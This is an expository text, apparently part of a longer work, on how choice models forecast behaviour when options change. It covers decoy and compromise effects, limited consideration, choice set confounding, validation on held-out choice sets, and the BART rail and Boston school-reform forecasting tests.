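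*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a decoy can have this effect even if people look at the same attributes throughout. Suppose a shopper ranks the beers on price and on quality, gives the price rank a weight of 40 percent and the quality rank 60 percent, and buys the beer with the lowest weighted average. With two beers on sale, the $2.60 beer scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.4, and the $1.80 beer scores 1.6, so the shopper buys the $2.60 beer. Adding the decoy moves the $2.60 beer to third place on price, which raises its score to 1.8. The $1.80 beer still scores 1.6, so the shopper now buys that one.

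The *compromise effect* is the tendency of people to choose an option more often when a new option makes it the middle of a range. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered one group of students two Minolta cameras, at $169.99 and $239.99, and half chose each. A second group could also choose a $469.99 model. In that group, 22 percent chose the cheapest camera, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive.

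Under IIA, the two cheaper cameras would have kept equal shares, at about 39 or 40 percent each. The compromise effect is a rise in the middle option's share relative to the other original option, so it always breaks IIA but need not break regularity. Here the middle camera's share rose from 50 to 57 percent, which would break regularity, but with just over a hundred students in each group, the rise could easily be chance.

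A violation of IIA is not in itself evidence against random utility, since a mixed logit can also violate IIA. The direction of the change is harder to explain. People who like the $469.99 camera best would probably prefer the $239.99 one to the cheapest. If they all did, the new camera would take its 21 percent entirely from the middle one, leaving the cheapest with 50 percent and the middle one with 29 percent. In the experiment, the cheapest camera lost share instead. A random utility model could fit a less extreme result, with 29 percent for the cheapest, 50 for the middle one and 21 for the most expensive, but only if everyone who liked the most expensive camera best also preferred the cheapest to the middle one.

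In Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. The 12-hour battery got 57 percent. Its share was 66 percent when the list also showed an unavailable 10-hour battery, and 40 percent when it showed an unavailable 16-hour one. All three groups had the same two batteries to choose from, so a random utility model would predict the same shares for each group. Similarly, a closed clinic that stays on the health authority's website might still affect how patients choose between the open ones.

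Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want pick the option that is easiest to justify. He told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices, and the attraction effect was about 17 points larger on average in this group. The compromise effect was hardly any larger.

### Numbers and real products

The students in these experiments mostly compared short lists of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could taste or see at least one attribute, or learned about it without numbers, and found no attraction effect in any. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share who chose normal grape from 53 to 39 percent, though the fall was only marginally significant. Frederick and colleagues also could not reproduce earlier experiments that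 had found the effect with more realistic products, including two by Simonson and Tversky.

They then gave different people the same choices in two formats. For the gambles, they showed the probability of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. For the televisions, they showed picture quality either as a rating or as a photograph. The table gives the share of choices that went to the option the decoy should have helped.

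| Choice | Numbers: without decoy | Numbers: with decoy | Pictures: without decoy | Pictures: with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of gambles | 14% | 28% | 24% | 26% |
| Second pair of gambles | 21% | 37% | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | 33% | 57% | 53% | 35% |

The apparent fall for televisions with photographs was probably due to chance. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 4,033 people online, the decoy had no clear effect with photographs but still worked with ratings.

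The attraction effect can be absent when options are described with numbers and present when they are shown as pictures. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports no decoy effect in choices between lotteries, while *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists experiments that found one in simple visual judgements, in animals and in slime mould. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* may explain why results with visual stimuli conflict. It reports a strong effect with star shapes, where one item was clearly superior to the decoy, and attributes earlier failures to shapes without such a clear difference.

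People also differ in how they respond to a decoy. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 participants chose, on average 52 percent of the time, the option that the decoy was expected to favour, where 50 percent would have meant no effect. Individual figures ranged from 38 to 68 percent. Only seven people differed clearly from 50 percent, and two of them were below it.

A website that lists clinics by waiting time and patient rating is much like the experiments in which decoys worked. Patients who choose from experience or on a friend's advice are in a very different situation. A forecaster would therefore need to know how patients learn about their options before adding a decoy effect.

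### Options that people overlook

People may also have stable tastes but notice only some of the options, which researchers call *limited consideration*. Suppose every patient in a town ranks clinic A above clinic B and clinic B above clinic C, and goes to the best clinic they have noticed. A and C are on the same street, so patients often notice them together.

| Clinics noticed | Patients while C is open | Patients after C closes | Clinic chosen |
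|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10% | 25% | A |
| B only | 20% | 50% | B |
| A and B | 10% | 25% | A |
| C only | 10% | | C |
| A and C | 30% | | A |
| B and C | 10% | | B |
| All three | 10% | | A |

While C is open, A gets 60 percent of patients, B gets 30 and C gets 10. After C closes, A and B get 50 percent each. A loses patients when a competitor closes because fewer people then have a reason to visit A's street. This violates regularity, although nobody's ranking has changed.

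The last column of percentages follows a rule known as *logit attention*, which removes every combination that includes C and scales up the rest proportionally to total 100 percent. Another rule would cross C off each patient's list. Those who had noticed A and C would then notice only A, so A would keep its 60 percent and B its 30. The remaining 10 percent, who had noticed only C, would not choose a clinic until they heard of another one. Both rules allow for limited consideration and fit the old shares, but they give different forecasts.

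Regularity always holds under the second rule. *Stochastic choice and consideration sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) proposes a model in which it also holds. Each option has its own fixed chance of being noticed, whatever else is available, so opening C can't make anyone more likely to notice A. Choices in a town like this would pass every test of random utility even though many patients overlooked the clinic they would have liked best.

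Testing these models properly requires choices from every possible set. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) collected them in an online experiment with 2,135 people and 12,297 choices. Participants chose from randomly assigned sets of up to five lotteries, or took a fixed payment of 12 tokens. To vary the difficulty, the researchers showed the lottery prizes as sums with up to five two-digit numbers, which participants had to work out. As the sums got longer, more people took the fixed payment, which needed no arithmetic.

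At the low and high levels of difficulty, the random utility model fitted the choices well. At the medium level the p-value was 0.092, meaning that if the model were true, chance would produce a misfit at least this large about 9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of an attraction effect. Aguiar and colleagues found much clearer evidence that no single distribution of rankings could explain behaviour at all three levels (p < 0.002). The logit attention model was not rejected at any level, or when they required tastes to be the same at all three (p = 0.66). It implied that 24 percent of people missed a better option at the highest difficulty, compared with 4 percent at the lowest. The published version, *Random utility and limited consideration* (2023), keeps the main conclusion that random utility fails here and logit attention does not.

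The clearer result assumes that a lottery is the same option whether it is easy or hard to understand. An economist could object that needing five sums to understand a lottery makes it a worse option, just as a long queue makes a clinic a different option, so people may rank it lower without overlooking anything. The tests also measured how well each model could fit choices from all the sets together, which is easier than predicting choices from a set left out of the estimation.

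Most choice data cover far fewer choice sets than this experiment did. Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, prove that analysts can sometimes separate attention from tastes in ordinary choice data by looking for asymmetric responses. In a simple logit, raising option A's price by a dollar increases option B's share by as much as raising B's price by a dollar increases A's. If people consider alternatives to A only when something about A changes, the two responses can differ. The analyst still has to make assumptions about how attention works.

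The distinction matters most to a forecaster when a change affects what people notice. If C closes and the authority sends all patients a list of the remaining clinics, everyone in the example will notice A and go there. A model that treated the old shares as tastes would fail to predict this, because it would imply that B's patients preferred B.

### When different people get different lists

Apparent context effects can also come from comparing different people. Suppose a region has 1,000 patients in the north and 1,000 in the south. Northerners choose clinic A 80 percent of the time and clinic B 20 percent, and southerners do the opposite. Clinic C is so poor that nobody uses it, and it does not affect anyone's choice. C is available to three quarters of northerners and only one quarter of southerners.

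| | C available | C not available |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners | 750 | 250 |
| Southerners | 250 | 750 |
| Patients who choose A | 650 | 350 |
| A's share | 65% | 35% |

An analyst who did not know where the patients lived could conclude that C was a strong decoy for A. They would then forecast that if C closed, A's share among patients who had access to C would fall from 65 to 35 percent, when in fact it would stay at 65 percent.

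Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson call this problem *choice set confounding* and prove that it can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every individual follows a logit (*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, 2021). A violation of regularity in such data therefore does not show that anyone's choices depended on the set, and no analysis of the shares alone can determine whether they did.

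If the records include where people live, the analyst can correct the error by weighting each patient in inverse proportion to their chance of having the list they had. A northerner with access to C had a 75 percent chance of having it and counts as 1.33 people, while a southerner with access had a 25 percent chance and counts as four. The group of 750 northerners and the group of 250 southerners then represent 1,000 people each, and A's share in both groups combined is 50 percent. The same calculation for patients without C also gives 50 percent, so the decoy effect disappears.

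Weighting works only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the list a person gets is unrelated to their tastes. Each kind of person must also have some chance of getting each list. If C were available to every northerner, the data would contain no northerners without C to weight up. When that chance is small, the estimates are unstable because a few people represent many others.

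The other correction is to put the characteristics, or *covariates*, into the choice model. Here the analyst would estimate A's share separately for each area and find 80 percent in the north and 20 percent in the south, with or without C. This method requires covariates that capture all the relevant differences in taste, and a correct formula for the choices. Tomlinson and colleagues consider these requirements harder to meet than knowing how people got their lists, at least where a website's algorithm chose the lists and the analyst has the information it used. Analysts can combine the two methods to protect against a failure of either, but the estimates become noisier.

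Tomlinson and colleagues looked for confounding in two surveys of travel in San Francisco that researchers often use to test models with context effects. Both surveys contain violations of regularity. For journeys to work, allowing each option to affect the appeal of the others improved the log-likelihood by 85 points, far more than chance would explain. Once the model included the travellers' characteristics, the improvement was only 20 points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The result for shopping trips was similar. Confounding is likely in these surveys because the people who prepared the data inferred each traveller's choice set from their answers. For instance, walking was an option only for people travelling less than four miles, and driving only for those with a licence and a car in the household.

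In hotel bookings on Expedia, by contrast, allowing for context effects improved the fit almost as much with customers' characteristics in the model (2,294 points) as without them (2,345). The effects may be real, but the recorded characteristics, such as the number of children in the party, are weak evidence of taste in hotels. Weighting weakened the apparent effects of price comparisons without removing them. It also made customers seem much less averse to high prices. Because Expedia tends to show people hotels that suit them, they can often take the cheapest on the list, and an unweighted model overstates their dislike of paying more. The researchers could not check whether weighting improved the forecasts, because they had no data on choices from randomly chosen lists of hotels.

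They checked this in simulated data. As they strengthened the link between tastes and choice sets, several standard models became more accurate on a hold-out sample with the same link but less accurate on choices from random sets. Weighting improved the logit's forecasts for the random sets.

### Using context effects in a forecast

A model that lets options affect each other's appeal improves a forecast only if the effect is real and also occurs in the new choice set. Frederick and colleagues' results with gambles show how much the second condition matters.

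Suppose a forecaster estimated from the first pair of gambles, shown with percentages, that a decoy adds 14 points to the favoured gamble's share. In the second pair, also shown with percentages, the favoured gamble's share was 21 percent without a decoy and 37 percent with one. The forecaster would have predicted 35 percent, while a logit model that gave the decoy no share would have predicted 21. When the first pair was shown with wheels, the share was 24 percent without a decoy and 26 percent with one. Adding 14 points would have given a forecast of 38 percent, so the logit's forecast of 24 would have been much closer.

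A temporary closure of C could show whether it acts as a decoy for A, if patients got their information the same way they would after a permanent closure. No such record exists for a new clinic D, so a model with a separate effect for each pair of clinics has no estimate of how D affects choices of A or B. The forecaster would have to infer one from D's attributes, such as its being farther away than A and having a longer wait. Whether those attributes make A more popular would depend on whether patients compare the two clinics.

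## What a fair comparison of the two approaches has to measure

A model with decoy effects and a model without them can fit a town's records equally well. To choose between them, or between any utility model and any statistical one, researchers have to compare forecasts for choice sets absent from the data used to fit either model. Which model forecasts better can depend on which records researchers hold back and how they measure error, so they need to decide both before they know the results.

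### Holding out whole choice sets

The usual test of a forecasting model uses a random hold-out sample. An analyst might fit a model to a random 80 percent of the clinic records and use it to predict the other 20 percent. Parady (2020), in *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling*, calls this internal validation because it checks whether a model works for other people from the same population. If clinics A, B and C were open throughout, everybody in both groups chose from the same list, so a rule that repeated each clinic's share from the first group would correctly predict its share in the second.

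Many researchers do not check their models on other data. Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, reviewed transport articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 92 percent reported how well a model fitted, but only 18.1 percent reported any validation. A good fit can be a poor guide to prediction. Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, found that a model that fitted the earlier period better did not clearly predict better.

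Analysts can also split data by person or by date. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) holds out some people entirely, along with the last few choices of everyone else. It then compares forecasts for people absent from the training data with forecasts for people whose earlier choices are in it. Neither split keeps a whole choice set out of the training data, except by chance.

Even with data from several choice sets, a hold-out test doesn't measure how well a model predicts choices from a new set if every set appears in both the training and test data. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) tests models on 5,000 choices from 12 choice sets. One of these models copies the shares observed for each set in the training data. With enough data, such a table of shares would do almost perfectly in a random hold-out test, but it can't predict choices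 from a thirteenth set.

The alternative is to hold out every choice from certain sets. *Decision Forest* (2019) tries both methods on supermarket purchases in 30 product categories. Its own model is a mixture of customer types, each of which chooses by answering a series of yes-or-no questions about what is on the shelf. One type of coffee buyer chooses Maxwell House if Eight O'Clock is also available and the shop's own brand otherwise, a pattern that no fixed ranking of the products can produce. The table gives the median error across the 30 categories, where zero is a perfect forecast.

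| Model | Purchases held out at random | Whole choice sets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| Mixed logit with a few types of customer | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Distribution over rankings | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| Logit in which products affect each other's appeal | 0.71 | 1.53 |
| Decision forest | 0.36 | 1.08 |

The decision forest's median error was a third of the mixed logit's on the random split, but only 28 percent lower on unseen choice sets. The logit in which products affect each other did better than the mixed logit on the random split, but not on unseen sets. Its average error there was 3.65, the highest of the five models, mainly because its error for nappies was 58.6. Since one category can distort an average this much, researchers should also report the error for each category.

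This test was probably easier than predicting choices after a clinic closes for the first time. A set held out at random may differ by only one product from a set in the training data. An analyst would have to hold out every set without C to imitate the closure of C, and every set with D to imitate the opening of D. Choice set confounding is also possible, since shops with different ranges may have different customers. The researchers inferred each shop's range from that week's purchases, so a product that nobody bought counted as missing.

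The held-out menus must not be used to tune the models either. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) holds out a tenth of the menus at a time and, for most models, chooses the settings by splitting the other nine tenths again. In the earlier study whose design it follows, the researchers chose settings by their accuracy on the test menus, which tends to make a model look better than it would on new menus.

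### What counts as an error

Suppose C closes, 30 percent of its patients go to A, 70 percent go to B, and no other patients switch. A's share rises from 50 to 56 percent. The table compares the forecasts of a logit and two nested logits with λ = 0.5. All three models treat patients as alike and fitted the old shares exactly, so no test on the old choice set could have distinguished between them.

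| | B and C in a nest | Logit | A and C in a nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely clinic, for every patient | A | A | A |
| Choices predicted correctly | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Average log score | −0.686 | −0.695 | −0.709 |
| Forecast of A's share | 56.4% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
| Error in A's share | 0.4 points | 6.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Forecast diversion ratio from C to A | 32% | 62.5% | 82% |
| Error in the diversion ratio | 2 points | 32.5 points | 52 points |

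The share of choices predicted correctly can be the same for models that give very different probabilities, because it counts only whether the most likely option was the one chosen. In Parady's example, a person picks the first of three options. A model that gave that option a probability of 34 percent, and each of the others 33 percent, scores one correct prediction, and so does a model that gave it 90 percent.

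The *log score*, which is the log-likelihood per choice, does separate Parady's two models. The first scores log(0.34) = −1.08 and the second log(0.90) = −0.11, where values closer to zero are better. In the clinic example, the models' average log scores are close together, partly because 80 percent of the patients never had to move. If the authority scored only C's former patients, the three models would get −0.61, −0.83 and −1.26.

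Log scores heavily penalise definite predictions that turn out to be wrong. A rule that sends every patient to the nearest clinic gives every other clinic a probability of zero, so a single patient who goes elsewhere makes the rule's average score minus infinity. The *Brier score* stays finite because it uses the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. An analyst can also judge such a rule on aggregate shares, although these can be right when the forecasts for individuals are wrong.

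The error in the diversion ratio is five times the error in A's share because C's patients are a fifth of the town. An authority deciding how many doctors A needs will care about the error in the share, and a competition regulator who wants to know which clinics are close substitutes will care about the error in the diversion ratio.

*Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) shows that the ranking of models can depend on what is measured. It compares eight utility models of supermarket shopping in weeks when a product went into or out of stock between Tuesday and Wednesday. The most detailed model predicted each household's purchases of popular products clearly better than the simplest logit did, with log scores of −0.092 and −0.115. All eight models predicted the change in total sales of those products about equally well, with scores from −2.30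 to −2.37, and one of the simplest did best. The detailed model would therefore be more useful for sending people individual coupons than for deciding how much stock to order.

Chance also causes some of the error in any forecast. Pathak and Shi simulated their models many times to see how large the error would be if the model were exactly right, and how often the true outcome fell within the models' 95 percent intervals. A three-point error is a bad sign if a model's intervals extended only one point from the forecast, but not if they extended five.

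Sometimes an authority only needs to know which of two policies is better. Suppose it wants to keep A from getting too crowded, and A's share would be 61 percent if B closed and 58 percent if C closed. Forecasts of 71 and 65 percent are much too high but put the closures in the right order. Forecasts of 59 and 60 percent are each off by only two points but put them in the wrong order.

This measure is hard to use because the authority normally carries out only one of the closures. For the plans that Boston rejected, Pathak and Shi compared forecasts with those of a logit refitted to families' choices after the reform. They counted a reversal only where the plans differed by at least one percentage point. Because the standard was itself a logit, it may have favoured logit forecasts over the others.

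### Separating the model from its inputs

Suppose a model forecasts that after C closes, 70 percent of patients under forty and 50 percent of older patients will use A. The authority expects equal numbers from each age group, so it forecasts 60 percent for the town. Only a quarter of the patients turn out to be under forty, and A gets 56 percent. With the right age mix, the model would have forecast 55 percent, so most of the error came from the authority's assumption about patients' ages. If A had got 60 percent, the original forecast would have matched the result only because two five-point errors cancelled out.

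Pathak and Shi separated errors in predicting who would apply from errors in predicting what they would choose. In one test, they replaced their predicted applicants with the families who actually applied. In another, they combined the predicted number of applicants from each neighbourhood with real families' choices, which shows how much error would have remained with a perfect model of choice. Utility and statistical models often share the same forecast of who will choose, and an error in it can make the worse model look better. The error measured with the actual applicants is therefore more informative for comparing the approaches. The school authority also needs to know the total error, because it has to plan before it knows who will apply.

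The inputs include travel times and choice sets. Dixit and colleagues attributed some of their errors to assumptions about which routes passengers considered. But researchers should not correct an input that the change has altered. If some patients leave the town's health system because C closes, the new list of patients is partly a result of the closure, and a model given that list would already have part of the outcome it is meant to predict.

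### Refitting the model afterwards

Once people have chosen from the new set, the analyst can re-estimate the same model on those choices. If the old estimates predict the choices almost as well as the new estimates do, the tastes that matter for the forecast were probably stable. The new estimates have an advantage if the analyst tests them on the data used to fit them, so a small improvement over the old estimates is only weak evidence that tastes changed.

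A large improvement is harder to interpret. The logit fitted to the three clinics puts A's utility 0.51 above B's. If A gets 56 percent after C closes, the refitted logit puts it only 0.24 above. Patients' rankings may not have changed at all, even though the smaller gap makes it look as if they now like A less. C's patients may have preferred B to A all along, and fitting the logit to the old shares could not have revealed this.

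Refitting can also help find the cause of an error. After the BART rail system opened, Train refitted a model to see whether the new service had important attributes that the old ones lacked (*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, 1977). To test separately for a failure of IIA, he made forecasts with two models that did not assume it. He also checked the walking-time data for mistakes.

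### Forecasts made in advance and serious benchmarks

A researcher who knows the outcome can try several models and report the one that matches it. A hold-out sample gives limited protection against this, because the researcher usually has the held-out data too. In *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, Pathak and Shi (2014) published their forecasts before Boston families had finished submitting their choices. They also named the outcomes they would check and the variables in a mixed logit that they had not yet managed to estimate.

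One study also applied its method to two earlier years with the same choice sets. This back-test shows how large the errors are when the options stay the same. If the errors are much larger after a reform, the new choice sets may be the reason.

The published forecasts included a rule without utility maximisation. It assumed that families would rank schools by official quality tier and then by distance, except in special cases such as when they already had a child at a school. Local officials had used similar ideas, so the rule was a realistic alternative. But it had no estimated parameters, while the logit had 89, fitted to nearly 27,000 ranked choices. If the logit did better, it might be because of the data it used rather than utility maximisation. A stronger benchmark would use the same data, for example by calculating past shares for each neighbourhood and type of family and renormalising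 them. The comparison also needs a strong random utility model, which a plain logit may not be.

Simulated tests can favour one side by design. *Choice Models and Permutation Invariance* (2023) adds an eleventh product to simulated markets where shoppers follow either a logit or a mixed logit, so one of the conventional models always has the right formula. The comparison leaves out an ordinary neural network because such a network cannot predict choices when the number of products changes. A fair comparison should report this as a result, since it is a serious weakness for predicting choices from changed choice sets.

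One closure is not enough to compare the approaches. If A's share rose to 60 percent, dividing C's patients equally would have predicted this better than the logit, but that could easily be luck. A small closure is also a weak test. If C had only 2 percent of patients, its closure could raise A's share by at most two points under random utility, so even a bad forecast would look accurate. Closures of larger clinics and openings of new ones are harder tests.

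Shops often change prices and run out of products. *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* treats each price change or stock-out as a small experiment and pools the results. This works if the changes are unrelated to demand after controlling for the week and the day. That assumption would fail if a product sold out because of a sudden rush of buyers.

### What each result would support

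| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A's share falls after C closes, with the same patients and no change at A or B | Models in which the choice set affects how people choose or what they notice. No random utility model allows it. |
| A's share rises to 68 percent, when the logit forecast 62.5 | A different substitution pattern from the logit's. Utility maximisation allows anything from 50 to 70 percent, so this is not evidence against it. |
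| A statistical model wins on a random hold-out sample but loses on unseen choice sets | Using it for new people and the utility model for new choice sets. |
| A utility model beats strong statistical models on several large changes | Using it for similar changes, whether or not people really maximise utility. |
| A strong statistical model beats good utility models on several large changes | Using it for similar changes. The utility models' assumptions did not help there. |
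| The utility model wins only when it has the correct inputs | Its account of how people choose. Better forecasts would require better predictions of the inputs. |
| Refitting the utility model hardly improves its forecasts | Stable tastes, at least those that affect these forecasts. |
| One model predicts individual choices better and the other predicts diversion better | Choosing the model according to the purpose of the forecast. |
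| A's share rises to 62.5 percent, as both the logit and proportional renormalisation forecast | Neither approach over the other, because they made the same forecast. |
| The forecasts differ by less than the sampling error | Neither approach. The researchers need more data or a larger change. |

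## Forecasts checked against a new rail line and a school reform

The best-known check on a utility model's forecast is McFadden's test on BART (Bay Area Rapid Transit), the San Francisco rail system. McFadden writes in Access Magazine that the official 1973 forecast gave BART about 15 percent of work trips. His team's logit model predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Daniel L. McFadden* repeats the two forecasts, 15 percent and 6.3 percent.

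Kenneth Train, then at Berkeley, reported a much worse result in a 1977 validation test. A logit model predicted that 12.3 percent of a sample of workers would use BART, but only 6.8 percent did.

### Forecasting a train from bus trips

Train fitted his model to 771 people's journeys to work in 1972. Of these people, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The estimates imply that they disliked a minute of walking about as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus, and a minute in a car as much as 2.5 minutes on a bus. Train attributed their greater dislike of time in a car to the strain of driving in rush-hour traffic.

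BART added three options, because people could walk, take a bus or drive to a station. Kenneth Train calculated the travel times for each and reused the alternative-specific constants for buses, so walking to BART had the same constant as walking to a bus. He then applied the model to about 635 people surveyed after BART opened. The test used these people's actual incomes and car ownership, so it didn't depend on a forecast of who would be commuting.

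The first two columns of figures in the table give the results. For the last two columns, Train removed walking to BART from everyone's choice set and dropped the four people who had walked there.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
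| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | | |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| All public transport | 25.9% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 18.4% |

The model overpredicted the use of public transport by 37 percent. This excess was as large as the error for people walking to BART, because the smaller errors for the other four kinds of trip roughly cancelled out.

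### Where the 6.3 percent comes from

With walkers excluded, Train's totals for BART are 6.3 percent forecast and 6.2 percent actual, the same as McFadden's two figures. McFadden's article doesn't explain how his team calculated his figures, but it is hard to believe that both match by coincidence.

If they are the same figures, the famous forecast leaves out the option that the model got most wrong. Train dropped that option after seeing the result, and said so, because he reasonably wanted to know how well the rest of the model worked. But a planner in 1972 would have had no reason to assume that nobody could walk to a station, and would have got a forecast closer to 12.3 percent.

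A forecast of 12.3 percent, though 5.5 points too high, would still have been better than the official forecast of 15 percent, which was about eight points too high. The official figure covered all work trips, however, while Train's covered only a sample. Beating the official forecast is also little evidence of how random utility models compare with statistical ones. McFadden describes that forecast as a very loose use of gravity model calculations, mixed with some enthusiasm for BART. Nobody seems to have fitted a good statistical model to the same survey.

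The match between 6.3 and 6.2 is also partly due to chance. The actual figure comes from about 39 BART users among 631 people, so its standard error is about one percentage point. McFadden later wrote that "we were lucky to be so accurate" (quoted in Pathak and Shi).

Train's calculation also shows how a logit treats a removed option. Deleting the walkers' 7.5 percent from the overall forecast and scaling up the rest would give BART 5.1 percent. The model gave 6.3 percent because it rescaled each person's probabilities separately. In the model, the people likely to walk to BART were also the most likely to drive or take a bus there, probably because they lived near the line.

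### Why the model expected people to walk

Train considered three explanations, one of which was IIA. A logit treats the two bus options and the three BART options as unrelated, so it could have overpredicted public transport for the same reason that it overpredicts bus use when a city paints some of its buses blue. He tried two models in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a kind of public transport. The first based the appeal of public transport only on the person's most likely option within it, and its forecast was 35 percent too high. The second, which resembles a nested logit, used all the options, and its forecast was 22 percent too high. Train concluded that IIA was not the main cause, but the second model removed about two fifths of the excess, so IIA may have mattered quite a lot.

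Another possibility was that walking to BART had drawbacks that no earlier option had. When Train refitted the model to choices made after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly below the one for walking to a bus. He also tested whether people valued time differently on the two systems. The walk to BART, for example, might be less pleasant than the walk to a bus stop because car parks surround many BART stations. He found no significant difference for walking, waiting or time on board, but the sample contained so few BART users that he could easily have missed one.

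The lower constant, which data on buses could not have revealed, measures the size of the problem but does not explain it. If all commuters were alike, the constant would have to be about 2.5 units lower to cut the share from 7.5 to 0.6 percent. In Train's model, that is equivalent to adding 37 minutes of walking to the daily round trip.

The last explanation was bad data. The researchers calculated travel times for 1975 from a computer model of the bus network that planners expected in 1980. They removed the bus lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining ones. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the 1972 data as in the 1975 data, although the bus system had hardly changed. This could explain why the model still overpredicted bus use after Train removed the BART walkers. It can't explain why the forecast for walking to BART was far too high.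 Planners knew where the stations were, and in a logit, longer walks to the bus would have raised that forecast further.

McFadden concedes in Access Magazine that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and underestimated how much car and bus access to BART mattered. Train's model predicted that 61 percent of BART users would walk to the station and 32 percent would drive, but in the sample 9 percent walked and 77 percent drove. Station car parks designed using the model would have been about a quarter too small, even though it predicted almost twice as many passengers as there were.

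McFadden's remedy is to ask people in detail about hypothetical choices that include the new option, as the Swissmetro survey did.

### Boston's new school menus

Forty years later, a school reform in Boston allowed a test without an unknown constant. The reform changed which schools each family could choose, but the schools already existed, so forecasters could estimate each school's average appeal from years of choices by families who already had it as an option.

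Until 2013, Boston had three zones for elementary schools. A family could apply to any school in its zone, any school within a mile of home and a few open to the whole city. From January 2014, each address had its own menu, mainly the schools within a mile and the nearest schools with good official ratings. A typical applicant to K1, a kindergarten year before compulsory schooling, gained three schools, lost 16 and kept nine. The menus for K2, the first compulsory year, changed by a similar amount.

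Pathak and Shi calculate that 84 percent of K1 applicants' first choices in 2013 would still have been available to them under the new plan. In 2014, 93 percent of first choices were schools that the same family could have chosen under the old plan. The reform was therefore mainly a test of forecasts about removing schools from families' options, and it provides much less evidence about adding them.

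The data were unusually good. Families rank schools, so the records include second and later choices. A computer then considers each child for the first school on the list. If a school has too many applicants, it provisionally keeps those with the highest priority, and the others go on to their next choice. Current pupils come first, then children with a brother or sister at the school, then everyone else, and a lottery breaks ties. Families can't gain by hiding their true order under these rules, and the school system told them so.

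Pathak and Shi forecast three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods:

- the chance that a child would get into a school in the top two official tiers if the family ranked all such schools first
- the average walking distance to the assigned school
- the number of children left without a place after the first round

All three depend on other families' choices as well, because places are limited.

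The forecasts came from a logit, a mixed logit and the simple rule mentioned earlier. The rule ranks a child's current school first, then a school that a brother or sister attends, then special programmes for children learning English. It ranks the remaining schools by tier and then by walking distance.

Like a random utility model, the rule gives each child a ranking of schools that does not depend on the menu, so it too satisfies regularity, although Pathak and Shi present it as an alternative to random utility. The study therefore compares tastes estimated from past choices with assumed tastes. If the rule had predicted better in every comparison, this would have been evidence against the logit's estimates but not against utility maximisation.

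### Why the logit failed in one grade

Pathak and Shi expected the logit and mixed logit to beat the rule in both grades, but the models did so only in K1. The table gives the overall error across the 14 neighbourhoods. This measure combines the squared errors, so a large mistake in one neighbourhood counts heavily. The mixed logit's results were almost the same as the logit's.

| Outcome | Logit, forecast applicants | Rule, forecast applicants | Logit, actual applicants | Rule, actual applicants |
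|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good school, K1 (points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| Chance of a good school, K2 (points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Children without a place, K1 | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

In K2, the rule predicted access to good schools and the number of children without a place better than the logit did. The logit also greatly understated the uncertainty in its forecasts. Its 95 percent intervals for access contained the actual result in only 36 percent of neighbourhoods.

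The main cause was the forecast of who would apply. When Pathak and Shi gave the models the actual applicants, the logit did better than the rule on every outcome, though only slightly better on children without a place. The rule's error for access in K2 rose from 13 to 22 points with the correct applicants, because its earlier success had come from two mistakes that partly cancelled out.

The applicant forecast went wrong in three ways. More children than expected moved up from K1 to K2 within the system. The forecasters had assumed that these children would stay in a programme with the same code, but the school system sometimes changed the codes between grades. The number of new applicants had been rising but fell in both grades. A new language test also reduced the number of K2 children who qualified for English-learner programmes, which surprised even the school staff working on the reform.

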